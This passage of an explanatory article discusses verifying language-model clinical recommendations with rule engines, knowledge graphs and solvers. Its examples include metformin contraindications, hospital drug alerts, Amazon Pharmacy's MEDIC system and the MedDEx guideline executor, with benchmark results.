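# Checking clinical recommendations from language models with rule engines and knowledge graphs

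## How a language model and a rule engine divide the work

Large language models are programs that learn from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage, one fragment of a word at a time. Given a patient's notes and a request, such a model can write a diagnosis, a radiology report or a care plan. The output needs checking because it may contradict the patient's record, recommend a drug the patient must not take, or depart from the clinical guideline, the published recommendations on which patients should or should not get which care. One remedy is to pair the model with a much older kind of program, built from explicit rules, stored facts or formulas, that always returns the same verdict for the same input.

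A language model's recommendations need checking by a second program because the model writes what plausibly follows, and a plausible sentence about a drug can be false of the patient in question. *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026) describes the result as fluent statements that are incorrect or unsupported, commonly called hallucinations. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can also identify every relevant fact in a record correctly and still follow the wrong branch of the guideline. Its experiments used models of seven to eight billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, so the error rates may not carry over to the strongest systems. Still, a wrong draft reads as smoothly as a right one, so a clinician cannot tell them apart by the prose.

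The older programs come in several forms, and a single drug, metformin, can show how they differ. Metformin is a common tablet for type 2 diabetes. About 14.4 million people in the United States filled a prescription for it in 2014, according to the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016). In patients with poor kidney function, it can raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of lactic acid. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), calculated from the level of creatinine in the blood and factors such as age and sex. The FDA lists an eGFR below 30 (in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size) as a contraindication, meaning that the patient should not take the drug. It advises against starting metformin when the eGFR is between 30 and 45, and says doctors should obtain an eGFR before starting any patient on the drug.

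A rule engine applies coded if-then rules to structured facts. *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes the "if" part of a rule as a test and the "then" part as what the computer does when the test is true. For example, if the draft starts metformin and the latest eGFR is below 30, then the rule returns "contraindicated". The collection of rules is called the rule base. Rules can chain, so that the conclusion of one satisfies the test of another. A doctor who has never programmed can read a rule and object to it. The engine needs the drug as a code and the eGFR as a number, so it cannot read a letter from the kidney clinic.

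A knowledge graph stores medical facts as linked pairs. For example, a link labeled "contraindicated in" joins metformin to severe kidney impairment, and a link labeled "contains" joins the brand-name drug Janumet to metformin. A program that follows both links finds that Janumet is contraindicated in severe kidney impairment, even though nobody wrote a rule about Janumet.

A solver determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Given "this plan starts metformin", "this patient's eGFR is 28" and "no plan starts metformin when the eGFR is below 30", it finds that they cannot. A solver is unnecessary for three statements but useful for hundreds. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) uses a solver called Z3 to find recommendations that conflict in patients with more than one disease.

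A risk model is a formula or trained predictor that turns patient data into a probability or score for an outcome, such as the chance of a heart attack within ten years. Like a rule engine, it gives the same output for the same input. But its output describes patients similar to the one being treated, and someone has to choose a threshold before the model can be used to flag a recommendation.

### One prescription, four runs

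Suppose a 71-year-old woman has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. Her record, which is mostly free text, includes an eGFR of 28 from last week. The model drafts a care plan that includes the line "start metformin 500 mg twice daily with meals". The line looks normal, and it would be right for many patients with her diagnosis.

The check begins with fact extraction, which turns free text into the structured facts that rules need. It takes the drug (metformin) and the action (start) from the draft, and the eGFR (28) and its date from the record. In recent systems, a language model often does this extraction too. Lu and colleagues restrict their model to a fixed list of permitted values for each condition, so it fills in a form instead of writing a summary. The engine then applies the rule. Both parts of the test are true because the draft recommends starting metformin and the eGFR is below 30.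 The engine returns the verdict "contraindicated" and can attach the rule and the facts that led to it. It will return the same verdict whenever it applies this rule to the same facts.

The eGFR may be missing from the engine's input, perhaps because the laboratory never ran the test or because the extraction step skipped a scanned letter containing the result. The engine then has no number to compare with 30, and the outcome depends on how a programmer decided to handle missing values, possibly without noticing. If the program treats the comparison as false, the rule does not apply and the metformin passes. A solver can fail in the same way. It looks for any eGFR that would make the statements consistent, finds that 60 would, and reports no contradiction. The solution is to add a rule, already supplied by the FDA's wording, that withholds metformin until someone measures the eGFR. The engine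 can then return "unknown" as a separate verdict instead of approving the drug.

In another run, the eGFR is present, but the extraction step misreads 28 as 82 or takes a value of 58 from two years ago. The engine correctly finds that the value is above 30 and allows the drug. Xie and Du describe this limit for solvers, writing that Z3's output is "formally correct relative to its input", and Lu and colleagues hold that a rule executor can be no more reliable than the patient data it receives. This failure is worse than a missing value because the wrong verdict comes with a neat justification.

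How accurately logic-based checkers find errors depends a good deal on the text. Galitsky tested several on medical question-and-answer pairs with planted inconsistencies, and his best configuration reached an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right.) He then tried 1,200 synthetic vignettes in which patients describe their complaints in their own words. No method scored above 0.39, and his own did worse than plain logic programming. He attributes these results to implicit symptoms, vague language and ambiguous context, which are common in what patients tell their doctors.

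In the last run, suppose the eGFR is 38 and the extraction step reads it correctly. The rule covers only values below 30, so the draft passes, although the FDA advises against starting metformin at 38. Adding a rule would close that gap, but a rule base that covers only kidney thresholds would still miss other risks. Suppose another patient has an eGFR of 52 and is due tomorrow for an X-ray procedure that uses iodinated contrast dye. The FDA says metformin should be stopped at or before such a procedure if the patient's eGFR is between 30 and 60, or if the patient has a history of liver disease, alcoholism or heart failure. The rule base has no rule for this. Its builders should keep adding rules, but passing every rule will never guarantee that a recommendation is safe, and clinicians may assume it does if the program shows the same green tick for both.

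The engine applied its rules to its facts correctly in all of these runs, but three times the patient still received a prescription that she should not have had, or should not have had yet.

### Where the rules can act

So far the rules have tested a finished draft, which is called an output check. Galitsky describes the same arrangement, in which the model proposes an answer and a reasoning module tests it against formal rules. An output check works whether a person or a model wrote the draft. It can also start small, since fifty well-chosen prohibitions are useful even if the rest of the guideline hasn't been encoded. Its weakness is that facts have to be extracted from both the record and the draft. It also tends to miss omissions unless the rules cover what a plan ought to contain as well as what it must not.

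Rules can instead make the decision and leave the model to write it up. MedDEx, a system built by Lu and colleagues, works this way. The model reads the record and fills in the conditions the guideline depends on. A rule executor then follows the guideline as a decision graph, testing a condition at each fork, until it reaches an end point with one or more permitted options. Finally, the model writes the plan from those options and their guideline text. Because the model takes no part in following the graph, the same facts always lead down the same path, and a reader can retrace it. In the metformin case, the executor would have excluded the drug before the model wrote the plan. However, this design requires someone to code the entire decision, not just its prohibitions, and the model could in principle still write something in the plan that the executor did not permit.

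A lighter arrangement uses rules to select guidance before the model writes. For example, an eGFR below 30 in the record triggers a lookup that adds the FDA's passage on metformin and the kidneys to the model's instructions. This is a targeted form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives passages found by search, such as guideline text. It takes little work to build, because the rule only has to identify the right passage. But the model may not follow the passage, and two retrieved passages may contradict each other, which Xie and Du found to be common among guidelines for one class of diabetes drug. A designer can also combine the two approaches by selecting guidance first and checking the output afterwards.

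When a check with a veto finds a problem, it can block the draft, delete the offending line or send the draft back to the model for another attempt. An annotate-only check leaves the draft unchanged and shows the clinician its finding, such as "eGFR 28 last week; metformin contraindicated below 30". If a check with a veto misreads an eGFR of 82 as 28, it denies the patient a good treatment, and if it deletes the line silently, the clinician won't know that anything was removed. An annotation can't remove a treatment, but it doesn't help if a busy doctor clicks past it.

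### From MYCIN to Clinical Quality Language

Doctors and programmers were arguing over this choice long before language models existed. In the 1970s a group at Stanford developed MYCIN, the best-known early rule-based system in medicine, to advise on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recounts that the group first planned an output check, a program that would monitor physicians' prescriptions and warn of inappropriate antibiotics. They realised that such a program would need expert knowledge of choosing antibiotics before it could criticise anyone else's choice, and that it would need data from three separate computers, so they built an adviser that asked the doctor questions instead. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight outside specialists rated treatments for meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's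 treatments, against an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, though on only ten cases. In the 1980s Perry Miller of Yale returned to the idea of criticising the physician's plan. His ATTENDING program asked the anaesthetist for a plan and then discussed its risks, an approach that Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, preferred to telling physicians how to practise medicine. Rennels and Miller describe a physician who proposes to induce anaesthesia with thiopental in a man with severe asthma and possibly a low blood volume. ATTENDING warns of airway spasm and a fall in blood pressure, suggests ketamine, explains why, and leaves the choice to the physician. This is an annotate-only check, applied to a physician's plan instead of a language model's. Later builders often coded the objections directly, as rules of the form "if conditions then criticism",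 and *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* cites reviews in which such unprompted criticism changed practice more than advice on request.

The other strand of the history is the attempt to share rules between hospitals, since rules written for one hospital's computers were useless to the next. In 1989 experts from universities, government and industry met at a Columbia University retreat centre and drew up the Arden Syntax, named after the place. It first became an official standard in 1992, and Health Level Seven International (HL7), a standards body for health data, adopted it in 1998 (Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues, *Evolution of the Arden Syntax*, 2018). Its unit is the Medical Logic Module, which HL7 defines as holding enough knowledge for a single decision, such as one contraindication alert. A metformin module would name the event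 that triggers it (an order for metformin), the data to fetch (the latest eGFR), the test (below 30) and the message to display. Hospitals could share the logic easily, but each stored its eGFRs differently, so the instructions for fetching them went between curly braces for every site to rewrite. This became known as the "curly braces problem". A newer language, Clinical Quality Language (CQL), came out of a collaboration that two US health agencies convened in 2013, and HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* (2026) has reached version 2.0.0. CQL accepts any scheme for arranging patient data, provided that someone supplies a description of it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and *Clinical Quality Language (CQL)*, a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, advises users to find out first whether their data are available, complete and consistently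 coded. Somebody also has to turn the guideline's prose into code. When Xie and Du used language models to do this, 80.1% of 565 rules came out exactly right.

### Counting the alarms

A check's catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of unsafe drafts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe drafts that it flags. A clinician who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on both rates and on the share of all drafts that are unsafe.

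Take 1,000 drafts of which 50 are unsafe, and a check with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 45 of the unsafe drafts and misses 5. It also flags a tenth of the 950 safe ones, which makes 95. The clinician sees 140 alarms, and 45 of them, about a third, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of drafts that are unsafe, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Changing one number at a time gives a feel for it:

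| Unsafe drafts per 1,000 | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe drafts flagged | Unsafe drafts missed | Safe drafts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 50 | 98% | 10% | 49 | 1 | 95 | 34% |
| 50 | 90% | 2% | 45 | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |

A higher catch rate saves four more patients from an unsafe draft but hardly makes each alarm more likely to be correct, whereas a lower false-alarm rate does. The last row shows the effect of a better language model. Because it writes fewer unsafe drafts, a larger share of the alarms are false, and the same check looks worse to the people who use it.

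A program's catch rate, the share of expert-endorsed comments that it also makes, depends on which comments are counted. HyperCritic was a Dutch program that read general practitioners' electronic records and commented on their treatment of high blood pressure. In *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, van der Lei (1991) gave the program and eight physicians the same 20 records, covering 243 visits. At least six of the eight physicians endorsed 260 of the resulting comments, and HyperCritic had made 118 of those, or 45%. It missed 93 endorsed comments about diagnosis, of which 80 were outside its subject and five depended on free text that it could not read. When van der Lei excluded all comments of these two kinds, the catch rate was 74%, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. Readers comparing these figures with a newer system's catch rate should check which comments were excluded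 from its denominator.

A check's measured accuracy also depends on who decides what counts as an error. Van der Lei had no agreed standard for treating high blood pressure, so he used the majority opinion of nine reviewers, one of which was HyperCritic. Agreement between them was poor, with a kappa of 0.20 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judged against the majority, 94% of HyperCritic's comments were right. The reported figures imply that about seven in ten of the comments under review were right to begin with, which helps explain why this result looks far better than any in the table. If a check had the same catch rate and false-alarm rate on 1,000 drafts, 50 of them unsafe, it would flag 37 unsafe drafts and 114 safe ones, so only about one alarm in four would be right.

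Van der Lei expected HyperCritic's false alarms to antagonise doctors, who had not asked for its comments but received them as a by-product of record-keeping. Making the program more sensitive would catch more errors but would probably lower the share of its comments that deserved attention.

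## Rule checks at work in hospitals and an online pharmacy

The unrequested comments that worried van der Lei are now routine in American hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, a rule engine compares the order with the patient's age, allergies, diagnoses and other drugs, and shows a warning if a rule applies. No language model is involved. Hospitals have used these alerts for much longer, and on many more patients, than anyone has used checks on a language model's drafts, so the alerts are a good guide to what coded rules achieve in everyday use.

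### Dangerous orders for invented patients

Much of the evidence comes from a test run by the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that surveys hospitals on safety and publishes the results. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A hospital enters invented inpatients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into its own record system. A clinician then orders drugs for them from a list that comes with the test. Many of the orders are dangerous, and experts took almost all of these from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The clinician writes down how the computer responds to each order. The hospital's score is the share of dangerous orders that set off a warning or a block.

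The list also includes harmless orders, which should not trigger alerts. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on these orders or take longer than six hours on the test, but fewer than 1% of hospitals are disqualified each year. The score therefore measures how many harmful orders a hospital's system catches, with only a crude check on false alarms. A hospital can raise its score by switching on more alerts, whether or not its doctors find them useful.

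Classen and colleagues collected the results of 2,314 hospitals from 2009 to 2018. The average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%, so in 2018 about a third of the dangerous orders still went through without a warning. Hospitals volunteer for the test, and those that take it probably care more than most about drug safety, so the national figure may well have been worse. In 2018 hospitals flagged 85.6% of the orders that basic rules can catch, such as a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, but only 46.1% of those that require checking more of the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result. The metformin order for a woman with an eGFR of 28 is in the second group.

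These scores could reflect problems with the rules themselves or with how hospitals installed them. To distinguish between these explanations, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested a commercial rule base, Medi-Span, before any hospital had adapted it. They gave it one version of the 2018 test with every alert switched on, and compared the result with the scores of hospitals that use the same product. They left out orders that depend on laboratory results or drug levels, because the vendor could not test those outside a hospital. Two of the five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span.

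| Dangerous order | Medi-Span with all alerts on | Average of hospitals using it, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsuitable at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsuitable with a diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Two drugs that duplicate each other | 100% | 75% |
| Two drugs that interact | 100% | 78% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Recorded allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route into the body | 50% | 95.3% |
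| All of the above, and single doses | 94% | 65.7% |
| Orders that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |

In most hospitals, many of the available rules did nothing. Nearly one in five potentially fatal orders passed without an alert in hospitals that had bought a product able to flag all of them. In every category, at least one hospital scored zero. Co and colleagues attribute the missing alerts mainly to local choices. A hospital can set how severe an interaction must be, or how far a dose must exceed the recommended one, before an alert appears, and it can turn off whole classes of warning.

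Missing facts also explain some of the gap. Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in the part of the record that the rules use. Without that status, the rule cannot give a warning, just as the metformin rule cannot without an eGFR. A laboratory test of a rule base does not reveal this problem because the tester supplies the facts.

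Hospitals did better than the product in only one category, the route by which a drug enters the body. Medi-Span's editors had considered some of the test's scenarios too unlikely to cover, and they are now adding them. Some hospitals also prevent such errors without an alert. Vincristine, a cancer drug, should go into a vein and never into the spinal fluid, so these hospitals have removed the spinal route from its ordering menu.

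Preliminary results from the 2024 version of the test, reported by Co and colleagues, also vary widely between hospitals. They cover two groups of hospitals, and all the hospitals within a group used the same record system and rule base. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% among the 17 hospitals in the first group and from 26% to 89% among the 16 in the second. Two hospitals with the same engine may give it different facts and act on different verdicts. Rule-based checks of a language model's drafts will probably vary in the same way, so a catch rate measured by the vendor is not enough to establish what the check catches on the ward.

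It is harder to establish whether a better score means fewer injured patients. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in their score. That is a large effect for a few more alerts, and some of it may come from other practices at hospitals that configure their alerts well.

### Why clinicians click past warnings

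A hospital gets credit for a warning in the Leapfrog test even if all its doctors would dismiss it. In practice, doctors dismiss many warnings. *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs* (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, 2025) cites earlier studies with override rates between 43.7% and 97%, and *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites rates as high as 95%. Dangerous orders can therefore get through after a warning as well as when no warning appears. If a hospital flags 66 of 100 dangerous orders and its doctors override even a quarter of those warnings, only about 50 of the orders are stopped or changed.

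The usual explanation is alert fatigue. Ong and colleagues describe rule-based systems that produce so many clinically irrelevant warnings that staff, who already have too many patients and too much to read, stop reading them. De Vito and colleagues add that many warnings are irrelevant because the rules use coded fields, while much of the information needed to judge a case is in the notes. Suppose a patient's allergy list includes codeine, but her notes record that it made her feel sick in 2009 and that she has since taken morphine, a related drug, without trouble. A rule that uses only the list will trigger a warning every time a doctor orders morphine, and the doctor will be right to ignore it.

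An override therefore doesn't prove that a doctor was careless. When two alarms in three are false, as in the first row of the table in the previous section, a doctor who overrides two-thirds of them may be making no mistakes. But true warnings look like false ones, so doctors who get used to clicking past false warnings soon click past true ones too. Hospitals know this and so have a good reason to switch alerts off, but doing so lowers the catch rate.

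Rule-based advice changes what doctors prescribe, but modestly. Ong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 68 trials, in which such systems improved prescribing behaviour by 4.4%. Changing prescriptions has proved much harder than catching errors, so a new system that catches nine errors in ten on test cases may still have only a small effect on what doctors prescribe.

### MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy

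Amazon Pharmacy uses rules at a different point, after the doctor has chosen the drug and before the patient reads the label. Doctors' instructions often arrive as free text full of abbreviations. A technician retypes them in a standard form, and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back, the pharmacy counts it as a near miss. If methotrexate capsules are prescribed once a week, for example, a technician who types "daily" instead of "weekly" could kill the patient.

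*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests the standard wording to the technician. Suppose the doctor has written "1 tab po qd for pain". First, a program with hundreds of pattern rules expands the abbreviations and corrects the spelling. Next, a small language model called DistilBERT marks the dose (one tablet), the route (by mouth), the frequency (once daily) and the purpose (for pain). Because the model only labels words and doesn't write any text, it can't make up an instruction. Finally, coded pharmacy logic looks the drug up in a catalogue, fills in any missing standard part, here the verb "take", and puts the parts in a fixed order.

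Before the suggestion appears, five rules can stop it:

- A part conflicts with the catalogue, such as the verb "apply" for a tablet.
- The model has found two values for the same part, such as two different doses.
- There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one.
- There is no frequency.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

When a rule blocks MEDIC's own draft of a direction, MEDIC suggests nothing and the technician types the direction unaided. The technician loses only the time that the suggestion would have saved.

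Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two systems in which a language model writes the whole direction. They trained the first, T5, on 1.5 million pairs of doctors' directions and pharmacist-approved versions. The second, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude, received up to ten examples in its prompt. Reviewers read the suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted those that would have caused a near miss if a technician had accepted them. T5 produced 1.51 times as many as MEDIC, and the best version of Claude produced 4.38 times as many. One of Claude's errors added a dose of insulin at bedtime. The models date from 2023, so the gap between MEDIC and a general-purpose model may be much smaller now.

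The comparison with T5 remains more useful because it shows where MEDIC's advantage came from. MEDIC made a suggestion for about 80% of the prescriptions, and on those T5 had only 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC. On the remaining fifth, MEDIC made no suggestions and therefore no errors, while T5 still made suggestions. The two ratios imply that roughly three-fifths of T5's errors fell in that fifth. T5's confidence scores stayed high on the cases it got wrong, so they couldn't be used to decide when to withhold a suggestion. MEDIC did better overall because a handful of simple rules withheld its suggestions on difficult prescriptions. The error count somewhat overstates its advantage, since technicians will also make some errors when they type difficult directions from scratch. The figures also suggest that T5 with the same rules would have outperformed either system alone, but a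 pharmacy would need 1.5 million examples to train it. MEDIC needed 1,000 labelled directions and another 10,000 that a program generated from them.

MEDIC can also check the directions that technicians type. It extracts the parts of the doctor's direction and of the typed one, compares them, and flags any difference. In a test, it flagged 95.1% of past near misses. All of those cases contained errors, so the test didn't measure how often MEDIC flags correct directions. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that the check performed differently in live use, which they attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

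The most important result comes from Amazon's live pharmacy system, where near misses related to directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) after MEDIC was introduced. Technicians also adopted 28.5% more suggestions and made 44.3% fewer edits afterwards. Few systems that combine language models with rules have been tried on real prescriptions, and this improvement is relative to an older system that already combined rules and machine learning. But the before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes at the pharmacy during the same period could have affected the count. Amazon also keeps the number of near misses confidential, so readers can't tell how many fewer there were. Because a near miss is an error that a pharmacist caught, the count would also fall if smooth, standard wording made pharmacists a little less watchful and more errors reached patients.

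MEDIC's rules also protect against only a narrow kind of error. They check whether the direction is complete and fits the drug, but they don't take the patient's kidney function into account. "Take one tablet by mouth twice daily with meals" would pass all five rules for the woman with an eGFR of 28. MEDIC does not handle directions with several doses, such as one tablet in the morning and two at night. Fewer than 2% of the pharmacy's directions are like this, but Pais and colleagues consider them riskier than the rest.

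### Language models that read what the rules cannot

If hospital rules raise false alarms because they cannot process patients' notes, a language model might read the notes instead. The model then judges the warning, and a person or a database supplies the order, which reverses the roles described so far. De Vito and colleagues built HELIOT to do this for allergies and other adverse drug reactions. When a doctor prescribes a drug, HELIOT looks up its ingredients, contraindications and side effects, using information from Italian medicine leaflets, and searches the patient's notes for ingredients that have caused reactions before. A language model then classifies the case, which determines whether HELIOT interrupts the doctor, shows a less intrusive notice or shows nothing. In the codeine allergy example, the note about morphine should be enough to prevent an interruption.

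De Vito and colleagues tested HELIOT on 1,000 synthetic cases. It interrupted in 45.5% of them, showed a quieter notice in 14.9% and showed nothing in 39.6%. They calculate that this is 50.2% fewer interruptions than a traditional system would make, which implies that the traditional system would interrupt in more than 90% of cases. The reduction therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases, and it would be smaller in a hospital whose patients have fewer harmless entries on their allergy lists. HELIOT's average F1 score across seven classes of reaction was 0.987, but synthetic notes tend to be explicit, and Galitsky's results on patients' own descriptions showed that accuracy can fall quickly when the text is vague.

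HELIOT can also suppress a necessary allergy warning if its model misreads a note or confuses two drugs, and the doctor would not know that a warning was missing. An ordinary allergy rule fires whenever it finds a match, so its mistakes are mostly unnecessary warnings. An average F1 score combines both kinds of mistake. Before using such a system, a hospital would want to measure, on its own notes, how many necessary warnings are lost for every hundred unnecessary ones removed. It might also prefer to use the model only to identify whether the patient has tolerated a related drug, and use a rule to determine whether the warning appears, much as Lu and colleagues do with guidelines.

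Ong and colleagues, in Singapore, considered a language model as a substitute for rule-based alerts. They wrote 40 complex cases, with a median of 13 drug orders each, and inserted 91 prescribing errors adapted from those that pharmacists had reported at their hospital. Six pharmacists each reviewed one set of seven or eight cases alone and a different set with the model's comments attached, in random order. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem and proposed an acceptable remedy without putting the patient at risk.

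The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only six pharmacists and 40 cases, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 for the comparison between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together). For errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52%, and pharmacists with the model found 66%, about 1.5 times as many as pharmacists alone. These results are encouraging, but the trial was too small to base hospital staffing decisions on.

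On its own, the model raised many false alarms. In the tests that Ong and colleagues used to choose between models, Claude found 51% of the errors, but only 35% of the problems it raised were real. Doctors who received its comments unfiltered would be no better off than with the alerts it was meant to replace. Supplying the hospital's own drug guidelines through retrieval-augmented generation improved the other four models, but Claude then found slightly fewer errors (49%). Newer models would probably find more errors with fewer false alarms, though the size of the improvement can't be determined from the trial.

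Unlike the other results, the pharmacists' accuracy for wrong doses fell with the model, from 52% alone to 43%. Ong and colleagues point out that the model had learned from general text and not from current dosing guidelines, and they compare the result with a study in which wrong predictions from an AI system made radiologists perform worse. Coded rules handle dose limits fairly well. In 2018 the hospitals using Medi-Span flagged about 80% of excessive doses but barely a third of the drugs that clashed with a diagnosis. The two tests differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but together they support leaving doses to the rules and giving the model the questions that depend on the patient's history. Ong and colleagues did not test that arrangement. They also did not compare their model with rule-based alerts, because the alerts vary so much between hospitals.

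In November 2026, MDCalc, a company known for its online medical calculators, launched CrossCover, a commercial product meant to check the answers that doctors get from chatbots. According to Yesil (2026), in *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI*, CrossCover sits between the doctor and the AI system. It removes details that could identify the patient before sending the doctor's question, and a feature called CrossCheck compares the answer with established medical evidence. Yesil does not say whether CrossCheck applies coded rules or relies on another language model.

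Yesil cites no evaluation of CrossCover and warns that its value depends on the databases behind it. On its blog, MDCalc argues for cross-checking in general because a language model sounds the same whether it is right or wrong and can make serious mistakes in something as simple as a risk score. That is a good reason to check a model's answers, but MDCalc's argument includes no catch rate or false-alarm rate for CrossCover. A tester could measure both with the Leapfrog test's method, by planting known errors in a set of AI answers, mixing in sound ones, and counting how many of each kind CrossCover flags. Co and colleagues recommend a similar test, at least once a year, for any AI application that hospitals use in ordering drugs.

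## Letting rules choose the treatment pathway in lung cancer and sleep apnoea

Hospital alerts and MEDIC's five rules check a choice that a doctor or a model has already made. Lu and colleagues built MedDEx, in which a language model reads the record, a rule executor itself chooses the treatment pathway, and the language model then writes the plan. They compared MedDEx with language models that apply the same guidelines unaided, and their intermediate results help show where MedDEx makes mistakes.

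### The rule pack and the three stages

Lu and colleagues turn each guideline into a rule pack, *B* = (*P*, *F*, *G*). *P* lists the conditions that the guideline depends on, such as whether a surgeon has already removed the tumour. *F* holds the rules for calculating derived conditions from other facts. A cancer's stage, for example, is derived from the size of the tumour and how far it has spread. *G* is the decision graph that the executor follows.

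MedDEx then processes a record, *x*, in three stages:

- **Reading:** (*ŝ*, *e*) = M(read, *x*, *P*). The model, M, fills in the condition values *ŝ* and extracts raw evidence *e*, such as the tumour's diameter.
- **Applying the rules:** *s* = *ŝ* ∪ *F*(*e*), then *O* = *R*(*s*). The executor calculates the derived conditions from the evidence and adds them to the extracted values, which gives the full patient state *s*. It then follows the graph to a set of permitted decisions, *O*.
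- **Writing:** *y* = M(write, *x*, *s*, *G*ₒ). The model writes the plan, *y*, from the record, the patient state and the guideline text for the decisions in *O*. If several decisions remain, the model chooses among them.

Each step along the graph has the form *v*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*v*ₜ, *s*), so the next point depends only on the current point and the patient state. Because every path also starts at the same entry point, identical facts always give the same path. The facts and the plan don't have this guarantee, since a model produces both.

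Two AI models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the rule code. Lu and colleagues checked its structure, tried it on examples from the guidelines, compared it with the source text, and froze it before the evaluation. They acknowledge that this was not independent clinical validation. The review was necessary, given the mistakes in the rules that Xie and Du's models drafted.

### One patient from record to plan

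Lu and colleagues trace one patient through the system. According to the record, a surgeon has removed the lung lobe that contained a 1.8 cm adenocarcinoma. One of two lymph nodes at the root of the lung contained cancer, and the tumour has a mutation, EGFR L858R, that certain drugs target.

Doctors stage lung cancer with three categories: T for the size and local extent of the tumour, N for the lymph nodes and M for distant spread. MedDEx's model extracts the evidence, and a stage calculator applies the published staging rules to it. A tumour of more than 1 cm and up to 2 cm is T1b, and this record has no mention of invasion or extra nodules that would raise the category. The positive node gives N1, and the absence of confirmed distant disease gives M0. The result, T1bN1M0, matches the reference stage.

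The router then tests the entry rules of nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order. Five are for metastatic disease and don't apply to this patient. The next rule checks whether the patient has had curative surgery. She has, so the router selects the scenario for treatment after surgery, and the model receives only the guideline text for that scenario. The model recommends osimertinib, a drug that targets EGFR mutations, for at least three years, as the reference plan does.

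A misread fact can be harmless or very harmful. A rival system, LCAgent, missed the positive node and still recommended osimertinib. The same mistake in MedDEx would not have changed the route, because the router checks for surgery before it checks the nodes. But if the model had missed the operation, the router would have checked the nodes and the tumour, found neither advanced, and classed the patient as "resectable", and the plan could have proposed removing a tumour that had already been removed.

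A missing fact can also lead to the wrong route. In metastatic disease, the router first checks for a mutation that drugs can target, and its last metastatic rule applies to everyone who is left. A patient whose mutation test has not come back therefore gets the same route as one who tested negative, much as a missing eGFR can let metformin pass a check. The model can record the mutation as "unknown", which at least flags the gap for the writing step. However, Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx with default values for missing facts, not a stricter version that would withhold a decision.

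### Scores on three benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx on three sets of cases, using models of seven to eight billion parameters without extra training. Two of the sets use invented patients. The first, MEGA-CDP, comes from *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 turned guidelines into trees of yes-or-no questions, then wrote a patient description for each path through a tree. The test set has 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines. The second, *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American group of cancer centres, with the end points of the tree as the answer options.

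The results below are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. In MedAgents, several copies of the model play specialists who discuss the case. MA-RAG retrieves more guideline text when its candidate answers conflict.

| Method | MedGUIDE accuracy | Model calls per case | MEGA-CDP conclusion agreement | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 68.77% | 1.0 | 83.17% | 1.0 |
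| MedAgents | 69.36% | 20.7 | 77.15% | 20.5 |
| MA-RAG | 69.27% | 1.1 | 83.71% | 5.9 |
| MedDEx | 69.70% | 2.0 | 96.29% | 2.3 |

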